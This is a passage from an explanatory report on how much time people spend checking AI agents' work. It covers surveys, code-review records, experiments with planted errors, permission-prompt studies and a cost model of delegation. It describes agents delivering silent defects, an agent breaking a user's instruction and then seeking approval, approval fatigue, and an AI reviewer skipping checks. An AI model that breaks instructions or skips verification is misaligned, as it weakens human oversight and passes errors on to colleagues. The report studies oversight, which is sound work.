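A survey by the research organisation Epoch AI seems to show a much smaller burden. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) covers 1,106 employed US adults, who answered questions in July about ten common tasks, such as analysing data and maintaining records. They used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, revised 27% more extensively, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%.

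The sample is stronger than Glean's in that the polling firm Ipsos recruited its panel by sampling home addresses instead of relying on volunteers. It also covers employed people, not only those who work mainly on computers.

Respondents to the Work AI Index reported that 36% of their AI sessions failed and needed a restart or substantial rework. This figure and Epoch AI's 5% could both be right, because the Index measured sessions and Epoch AI measured finished outputs. Someone who rejects two drafts of a letter and makes a small correction to the third has had two failed sessions but used one output with a minor edit.

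Light editing could mean that the output was good or that nobody checked it properly. Only 6% of outputs went out unchanged, so people usually read enough to alter something. But someone can change a word in a workbook's summary without looking at its formulas. In the Work AI Index, 39% of AI users admitted that they sometimes deliver AI-assisted work without fully checking it. BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output* reports that 77% of daily users in Workday's survey said they reviewed AI work at least as carefully as work by people. Both results can be true, since a person who is usually careful can sometimes skip a check.

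The size of an edit is also a poor measure of how long the review took. If an agent has replaced a SUM formula with a number, restoring the formula takes seconds, but finding the error could take an hour. A reviewer who spends an hour checking and finds no errors makes no edit. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between the amount of editing and the time saved, and cautions that editing is not a direct measure of quality.

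Workers in the survey reported saving time in 37% of cases when AI did part of a task and in 53% when it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Checking may be one reason, but some people may have used AI to do a more thorough job.

### Polished work that colleagues have to repair

An error that the person using AI misses may take up someone else's time. In September 2025, researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab named one version of this problem "workslop", which they defined as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward (quoted in Fortune, 2025). A typical example is a report that reads well but makes no sense.

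In a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. According to Accounting Today's *37% of AI time savings eroded by need to review*, employees estimated that workslop made up 15.4% of the content they received at work. That share probably applies only to people who had encountered workslop. If it were an average over everyone, the 40% would have had to classify almost two fifths of their incoming content as workslop.

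The researchers report in the Harvard Business Review that recipients spent an average of just under two hours dealing with each incident. They used recipients' salaries to estimate the cost at $186 a month per person. The figure is rough because it relies on people's memories of irritating events, and the worst cases are the easiest to remember.

Recipients also had to judge whether a colleague had used AI and whether the work was inadequate. They could easily have blamed AI for a bad report that a person had written. Bad reports were common before AI, and the survey does not show how much time employees used to spend repairing them. BetterUp may also have an interest in the result because it is, as 404 Media notes, a workplace performance consultancy.

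The two hours also don't measure the average time spent dealing with AI work, because the definition of workslop excludes everything that was good enough. It excludes most faults that recipients don't notice, too. A workbook with a total that no longer updates has plenty of substance, and a colleague who doesn't notice the fault spends no time on it and has nothing to report in a survey.

In November 2026, the Israeli news site Walla reported in *ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?* ("Has AI saved you time?") that about 66% of workers in an international workslop study had spent extra time checking colleagues' faulty AI output. This does not show a rise from the original 40%, which was the share of US employees who had received workslop within a single month.

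In September, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, complained that employees were passing unreviewed AI output to coworkers. *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026) adds that demand for people to clean up AI work is rising on freelance marketplaces. Freelancers therefore bill for some of this work, and a survey of employees would miss that cost.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

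Programmers leave better records than most office workers. At many software companies, a developer submits each change as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on and approve before it joins the main program. The system records who did what and when.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used work records to follow 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of active developers also grew, so the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

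The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became thinner, with the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a person falling from about 39% to 21%. Applied to the growth in volume, these percentages give a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

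| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were therefore commenting on more changes than before, even though the share of changes they commented on had nearly halved. Supervision had increased as a workload for reviewers but decreased relative to the amount of code.

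He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes after adopting AI, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers point out that these measures miss many defects and do not show how easy the code will be to maintain. An unnoticed error could stay in a program for months before anyone reversed the change that caused it.

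These records do not show how many hours people spent reviewing. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval, after adjusting for their size, but this is elapsed time, which includes waiting. A change can wait two days for a reviewer who then spends five minutes on it. Approvals without comment don't show review time either, since the reviewer may have read the change carefully for an hour or not read it at all.

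This company was also unusually favourable for AI, with many new projects and no limits on tool budgets. After allowing for changes that affected every developer in the same month, He et al. estimate that adopting and using AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the doubling may have had other causes.

Other evidence suggests that reviewers are under pressure at more than one company. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review code, most respondents reported more pull requests and named low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a source of pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents records from 224 organisations that publish AI-related code on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures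 by contributor removed the gap. A few prolific users of AI may therefore account for much of the unreviewed code.

### More code, fewer extra releases

A study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub measures how much of the extra code reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, was much larger for the early stages of work:

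| Stage | Increase after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Saved code changes ("commits") | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Released versions | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. AI can write code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25. A value this low means that more AI output is of little use without more human work.

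A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let X be the amount of code and H the human work that follows, both starting at 1, with equal weights:

Y = (½X<sup>−3</sup> + ½H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If X rises by 180% to 2.8 and H stays at 1, finished output Y rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y by no more than 26%. The full model has several such stages, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

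A shortage of reviewers could explain the pattern, but so could a shortage of good ideas or a habit of publishing once a quarter. Each release may also contain more features than it used to, in which case counting releases understates the gain. On four large app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps in most cases but no increase in total use of new apps in their first three months. Customers' attention may therefore be another bottleneck.

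### Why software may not stand for office work

Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields. Software development is the most advanced use of generative AI so far, and it has safeguards that most offices lack. Programmers can run automatic tests, see which lines an agent changed and restore an earlier version. Someone who receives a workbook by email usually has no list of changed cells, and no system records whether they opened any hidden sheets.

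Review in offices could be slower because the reviewer has to search the whole file, but the recorded time could be shorter because no one has to approve a spreadsheet before sending it.

Comparable records of office staff are scarce. The closest are probably Wang and colleagues' screen recordings of 48 freelancers, few of whom gave AI a whole task to do. Glean analysed millions of interactions on its own platform as well as the survey answers. Platform logs can show how often someone repeats a prompt, but not how long they spend reading the resulting report in Word.

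*Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a workplace survey in which heavy AI users spent up to 90 minutes more at work each day. Checking could account for part of this, but people with too much to do may also be the most likely to turn to AI. Employers may raise their expectations too. *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 1,068 US computer workers, in which 46% of AI users said their employers expected them to handle more work after they started using it. Records from He and colleagues show a smaller change among developers, who were active on about one more day a month. The share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

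### Whose time, compared with what

These studies disagree partly because they count different people's time and compare it with different things:

| Study | Whose work or time | Comparison with work before AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hinds and colleagues | The person using AI, mostly | None for supervision |
| Epoch AI | The person using AI | From memory |
| BetterUp and Stanford | The person who receives the work | None |
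| He and colleagues | Authors and reviewers | The same developers' earlier records |
| Demirer and colleagues | Authors | Similar developers a year earlier |

The comparison with earlier work matters because people also make mistakes, and offices already checked their reports before using agents. If a manager used to spend 20 minutes checking the analyst's monthly report and now spends 50, the agent has added 30 minutes of review. A survey that measures only the time spent checking AI work would count all 50.

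A survey of only the person using AI would leave out the manager's time. An analyst who now needs 1.5 hours for a report that used to take five would truthfully report saving 3.5 hours, but the team saves only three because the manager who receives the report needs an extra half hour. If the report went to ten managers who each needed the extra half hour, the team would lose 1.5 hours, and the analyst would still report saving 3.5.

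Survey respondents also misremember how long they spent checking, and it is hard to know whether they report too much time or too little. He and colleagues cite studies of early code-completion tools that found little or no measurable effect, although developers thought the tools had helped. People may just as easily overestimate the time they spend checking, especially when the work is tedious. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), adds that checking has no obvious end, because the worker doesn't know whether any errors remain. The hours in these surveys therefore show how long people chose to check, which may be more or less than the work needed.

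## How well people check AI work, and what checking costs

Surveys and work records measure how long people spend checking AI work, but not how many errors they find. Engineers and psychologists studied similar questions in factories and aircraft decades before AI agents existed, and their explanations of why supervision fails also apply to offices.

### Why supervising a machine is difficult

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants where computers ran the process and people watched for faults. Designers often regarded people as unreliable, yet left them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. One of these was monitoring, which Bainbridge thought people could not do well when faults were rare. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Making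 operators write down the readings did not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Checking an agent's workbook is easier in some ways, because the workbook doesn't change during the check and the reviewer can take breaks. But it can be just as monotonous, because most of the cells are correct. Bainbridge recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but when an agent replaces a formula with the right number, nothing looks wrong until an input changes.

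Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, considered a computer that recommends a solution for a person to accept or reject. The person is responsible for the outcome and can in principle overrule the computer, but in practice may accept everything for fear of wrongly overruling it, or reject everything out of distrust. Woods called this a double bind of responsibility and authority. The person could instead solve the problem independently and compare the answers, but then the computer saves little work. Woods also noted that researchers knew very little about how well people can tell a computer's good solutions from its bad ones.

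In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an essay republished by the Kansas Press Association, Karen Feigh uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental effort it takes to check generative AI's work. Writers usually know when a report is finished, but reviewers have no similar way to know when they have finished checking, because an error could be anywhere and take any form. When reviewers find an error, they also have to correct it and check the correction.

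A file that passes review can still contain an error. Suppose that a quarter of an agent's files contain an error and that a review finds 70% of the errors. Out of 1,000 files, the reviewer finds errors in 175 and misses them in 75, and the other 750 are correct. A file that passes then has a 9% chance of containing an error (75 out of 825). A second review of the same quality would lower the chance to about 3% if its misses were independent of the first. Each further review would take just as long but reduce the risk by less.

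Rare errors may also be harder to find. Feigh cites research on airport security, where screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones because they readily conclude that there is nothing to find. If the same is true in offices, reviewers will catch a smaller share of an agent's errors as the agent improves. The evidence is only suggestive, because searching luggage is quite different from reading a workbook.

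### Experiments with planted errors

People missed many spreadsheet errors before they had AI. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Students working alone found 63% of the errors, and groups of three found 83%, mostly by pooling what their members had already found. A reviewer who misses a third of the errors in an agent's workbook may therefore be doing no worse than reviewers did before AI.

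In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people supervise a coding agent by having 36 participants each use one to produce six short Python functions. Two of the agent's functions were correct, two contained an error that made the supplied tests fail, and two contained a defect that the tests did not detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a member's bill. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

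Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers traced how far people got with each one:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Agent delivered a silent defect | 71 |
| Person checked beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checks addressed the task's own requirements | 40 |
| Checks produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Person recognised the defect | 30 |
| Person fixed it | 26 |

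The other two fixes came from other methods, such as reading the code directly. Few people skipped checking altogether, but in 23 tasks people ran only general checks, such as repeating the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. Five times, someone produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They presumably spent some of the extra time making repairs, so five more minutes of checking might not have been enough in the tasks where they left the defect in.

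Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Seeing how their first solutions had done seems to have helped, though practice may also have contributed. An obvious failure had a briefer effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the true drop may be smaller. Even so, an office agent may make dozens of correct edits between errors, and one visible failure is unlikely to keep its user alert for that long.

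People can also check an agent by reading the record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company and a web-browsing agent. One task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six users noticed.

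In the second experiment, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw the agent's steps as a flowchart and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. That is a weak test of whether an answer is right, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

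The researchers then built a display that linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the display and 73% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. They took just under four minutes per answer either way. The display made checking feel easier, but when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the display and 3.6 without it.

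AI can also make people better at checking. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed requests for court judgments against defendants who had not responded. With an AI assistant, their accuracy on the legal requirements improved by 6% and they spent over 25% less time on each one. This was probably easier than an open-ended review because people had a list of requirements to check.

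### Approving actions one at a time

Many harnesses ask a person for approval before an agent sends, shares or deletes something. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested such approval requests with 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions about email, documents or purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv and asks for permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient and file name look fine, so a person can spot the problem only by looking at the earlier steps.

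| What the person saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information roughly halved the number of bad approvals and doubled the time. The difference between the last two rows could be chance.

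Half the requests the volunteers saw were forbidden, but office workers would rarely see one. If one request in 100 were forbidden and people decided as they did in the experiment, those shown the short description would refuse the forbidden request 45% of the time but would also refuse about eight of the 99 legitimate ones. Only about one refusal in 20 would be justified, and the ratio would be nearly the same with the fullest display. People would then have good reason to stop refusing.

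This helps explain approval fatigue, in which people approve requests with little thought after seeing too many. Inadequate review by the user contributed to 105 of 290 cases in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of them, the harness had approved the action automatically, often because the user had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

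Fewer permission prompts would reduce the fatigue. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that running Claude Code inside a restricted area cut its prompts by 84%. The restriction helps only if someone sets its boundary correctly, and an agent can still overwrite a formula in a workbook it is allowed to edit.

A product could instead learn which actions to allow from a user's past approvals. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. In that case, the product would be learning from approvals the user hadn't really thought about.

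*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that employers look for signs of reviewer fatigue in their records, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. It also suggests using "canaries", test items with known faults, and giving reviewers a break or new training when they miss one. Bainbridge opposed a similar idea, arguing that operators would stop trusting a computer if someone artificially increased its failure rate. Telling reviewers about the test items in advance could reduce that problem, though reviewers might then behave differently.

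### The expected cost of a delegated task

Checking is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents would cost more than the time it takes. A simple formula gives the expected number of minutes that a delegated task costs everyone involved:

cost = briefing + review + p·d·repair + p·(1 − d)·loss

Here p is the chance that the agent's work contains an error, and d is the chance that the reviewer finds it. Repair is the time needed to fix an error the reviewer finds. Loss is the time that people who use the work later lose because of a missed error.

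Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to prepare an expense summary by hand. With an agent, the analyst spends 5 minutes on briefing and 15 on review. The agent makes an error a quarter of the time, and the review finds 70% of errors. A repair takes 30 minutes, and a missed error costs 300. The first row of the table gives the result, and the others change one assumption each:

| Case | Briefing | Review | Repair | Later users | Total |
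|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.25, loss = 300 | 5 | 15 | 5.25 | 22.50 | 47.75 |
| p = 0.25, loss = 600 | 5 | 15 | 5.25 | 45.00 | 70.25 |
| p = 0.05, loss = 300 | 5 | 15 | 1.05 | 4.50 | 25.55 |

In the first case, delegation saves about 12 minutes overall, but nearly half of the time still spent is later users' time. The analyst spends only 25.25 minutes, so delegation appears to save almost 35. If a missed error takes up 600 minutes of later users' time, delegation takes longer overall than doing the work by hand, although the analyst's time does not change. With a more accurate agent, review takes up the largest share of the time.

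The time lost to a missed error is the hardest number to estimate, because a few errors waste far more time than the rest. If 99 missed errors in 100 each waste 300 minutes and the other wastes 500 hours, the average loss is 597 minutes, almost the same as in the second row. An analyst could go for years without encountering a 500-hour error and conclude that delegation was saving time.

The comparison with 60 minutes also assumes that the analyst never makes mistakes. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) proposes a fairer measure, which divides the time saved by the increase in missed errors. In the example, delegation saves the analyst 34.75 minutes per task but leaves 7.5 missed errors per 100 tasks. If the analyst's work by hand had no errors, delegation would save time overall as long as each missed error led to less than 463 minutes of lost time. If work by hand left three missed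 errors per 100 tasks, that limit would rise to 772 minutes.

The consultants in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment did worse with GPT-4 on a task chosen to mislead it. By this measure, using GPT-4 on that task was worthwhile only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes.

### How long to check

Lijo also models how detection depends on time. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e<sup>−V/κ</sup>, where κ is the average time it takes to find one. For the analyst, a 70% chance of detection in 15 minutes corresponds to a κ of about 12.5 minutes. Different review times then give these costs in the first case:

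| Review | Errors found | Analyst's time | Later users' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| 5 minutes | 33% | 12.5 | 50.2 | 62.7 |
| 15 minutes | 70% | 25.3 | 22.5 | 47.8 |
| 21 minutes | 81% | 32.1 | 13.9 | 46.0 |
| 40 minutes | 96% | 52.2 | 3.0 | 55.2 |

The best time to stop is after about 21 minutes, beyond which another minute of searching takes more time than it saves. The analyst would need to know p, κ and the loss to calculate this, so in practice it is still unclear when to stop checking. The analyst also has an incentive to check too little, because a five-minute review makes them look twice as fast as a 15-minute one, even though it raises the total time above the 60 minutes needed to do the work by hand.

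If the agent makes an error only 5% of the time, the formula gives a total of 20 minutes without the 15-minute review and 25.55 minutes with it. The review saves time only if the error rate, p, is above about 8%. But to be 95% confident that the rate was below that, the analyst would have to check 37 jobs in a row thoroughly and find no errors. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it.

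Trusting an agent too much does more harm than trusting it too little. In Lijo's main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average. A worker who thinks the agent errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task, but leaves everyone together 33.5 minutes worse off once the extra missed errors are counted. A worker who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does wastes only about 7 minutes.

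*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that work will increasingly go out unchecked, because the cost of automating it is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. The records of the company that doubled its output fit this, since people there reviewed more code than before but a smaller share of the total. If nobody checks a report before it goes out, each reader has to check it separately. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) describes the same problem with scientific papers, which an author writes once and every careful reader has to verify again.

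### Comparison with measured review times

In the constructed case, review takes 25% as long as doing the job by hand. OpenAI's GDPval study found a similar share for professional work. According to the figures Lijo quotes, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes, or 27% as long, to review an output. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's work 39% of the time.

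GDPval's researchers assume that the expert finds every unsatisfactory draft and then redoes the whole job. In the formula, d is 1, repair is 404 minutes and p is 0.61:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The expert therefore works 1.12 times as fast as without AI. OpenAI's announcement described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure includes only the model's time. The true speedup may be higher than 1.12, because a draft can be slightly worse than an expert's and still be usable, and many faults can be fixed without redoing the whole task. But even if every draft were perfect, a 109-minute review would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, which brings the speedup closer to this limit without raising the limit.

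The calculation assumes that experts find every bad draft. If they found only 70% of them, they would redo fewer jobs, and the average time per job would fall to 286 minutes. The work would appear to go 1.4 times as fast, but 18% of jobs would go out with a bad draft.

Review can take a larger share of the time. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical research coordinators extracted information from trial protocols into a spreadsheet. They took a median of 90 minutes to review and correct a spreadsheet that AI had filled in, and 150 minutes when they started from an empty one. That is a useful saving, but reviewing and correcting still took 60% as long as the manual work. At that ratio, the analyst's summary would need 36 minutes of review and repair. With the same 22.5 minutes of later losses, delegating it would take 63.5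 minutes in total, longer than doing the work by hand.

### Automatic checks

Software could do some of this checking, most simply by comparing the file before and after the edit. For the manager's workbook, a cell-by-cell comparison would show that B4 changed from 340 to 430 and that B5 changed from a formula to the number 2,430. The manager could spot the mistake in seconds. A comparison that included the workbook's settings would also show that a sheet had become visible. But a comparison could not show whether 430 was the right figure for travel, and if an agent rewrote a whole report, the comparison would list almost every paragraph as changed.

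A fixed rule can raise an alarm without anyone reading the list. For example, a rule could forbid replacing a formula with a number, or require the agent's invoice count to match the accounting service's. Such rules catch only damage that someone anticipated. They also raise false alarms, for instance when a user has asked for formulas to be replaced with static values.

In Lijo's model, if such tools halved the average time the analyst needs to find an error, the total cost at the best review time would fall from 46.0 to 33.6 minutes. Halving the agent's error rate would lower it by the same amount. But faster checking would also halve the missed errors, from 4.6 to 2.3 per 100 tasks, whereas with a more accurate agent the analyst would check less and miss as many as before. This result depends on the analyst knowing the error rate and choosing the best review time, which few people do.

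A second agent can look for errors that nobody has written a rule for. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information, which is similar to leaving invoices off a list. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the combined reviews might also give someone a long list of supposed errors to check.

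Even a reviewing agent that is good at finding errors can miss them if it is told they are rare. Lijo had Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure, against company filings. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When it gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 cases, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. The low rate did give the reviewer a reason to skip lookups, because the prompt also stated the cost of each lookup and each missed error, and at a 3% error rate a full check was not worth the cost.

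Automatic checks could also help people decide what to review. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran an AI tool on six kinds of financial document work and calculated how much of the output a person would have to check to keep the remaining errors below 1%. If the tool gave no confidence ratings, the person would have to check everything. If it cited its sources and rated its confidence, the share fell to 49%. Having the tool check its own work lowered the share only to 44% and took nearly twice as long.

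By Ahuja's count, self-checking kept errors below the limit in 16 of 20 setups, and citations with confidence ratings did so in 17, yet Ahuja describes self-checking as the only method that failed. A reviewer can't safely ignore half the output with either method without first testing the method on similar documents.

An automatic checker can save time overall even if it misses many errors. If one found and repaired 43% of the errors in the analyst's summaries without taking any extra time, the analyst could stop reviewing the summaries and the total time would still be 47.75 minutes. But later users would then spend 42.75 of those minutes, up from 22.5.
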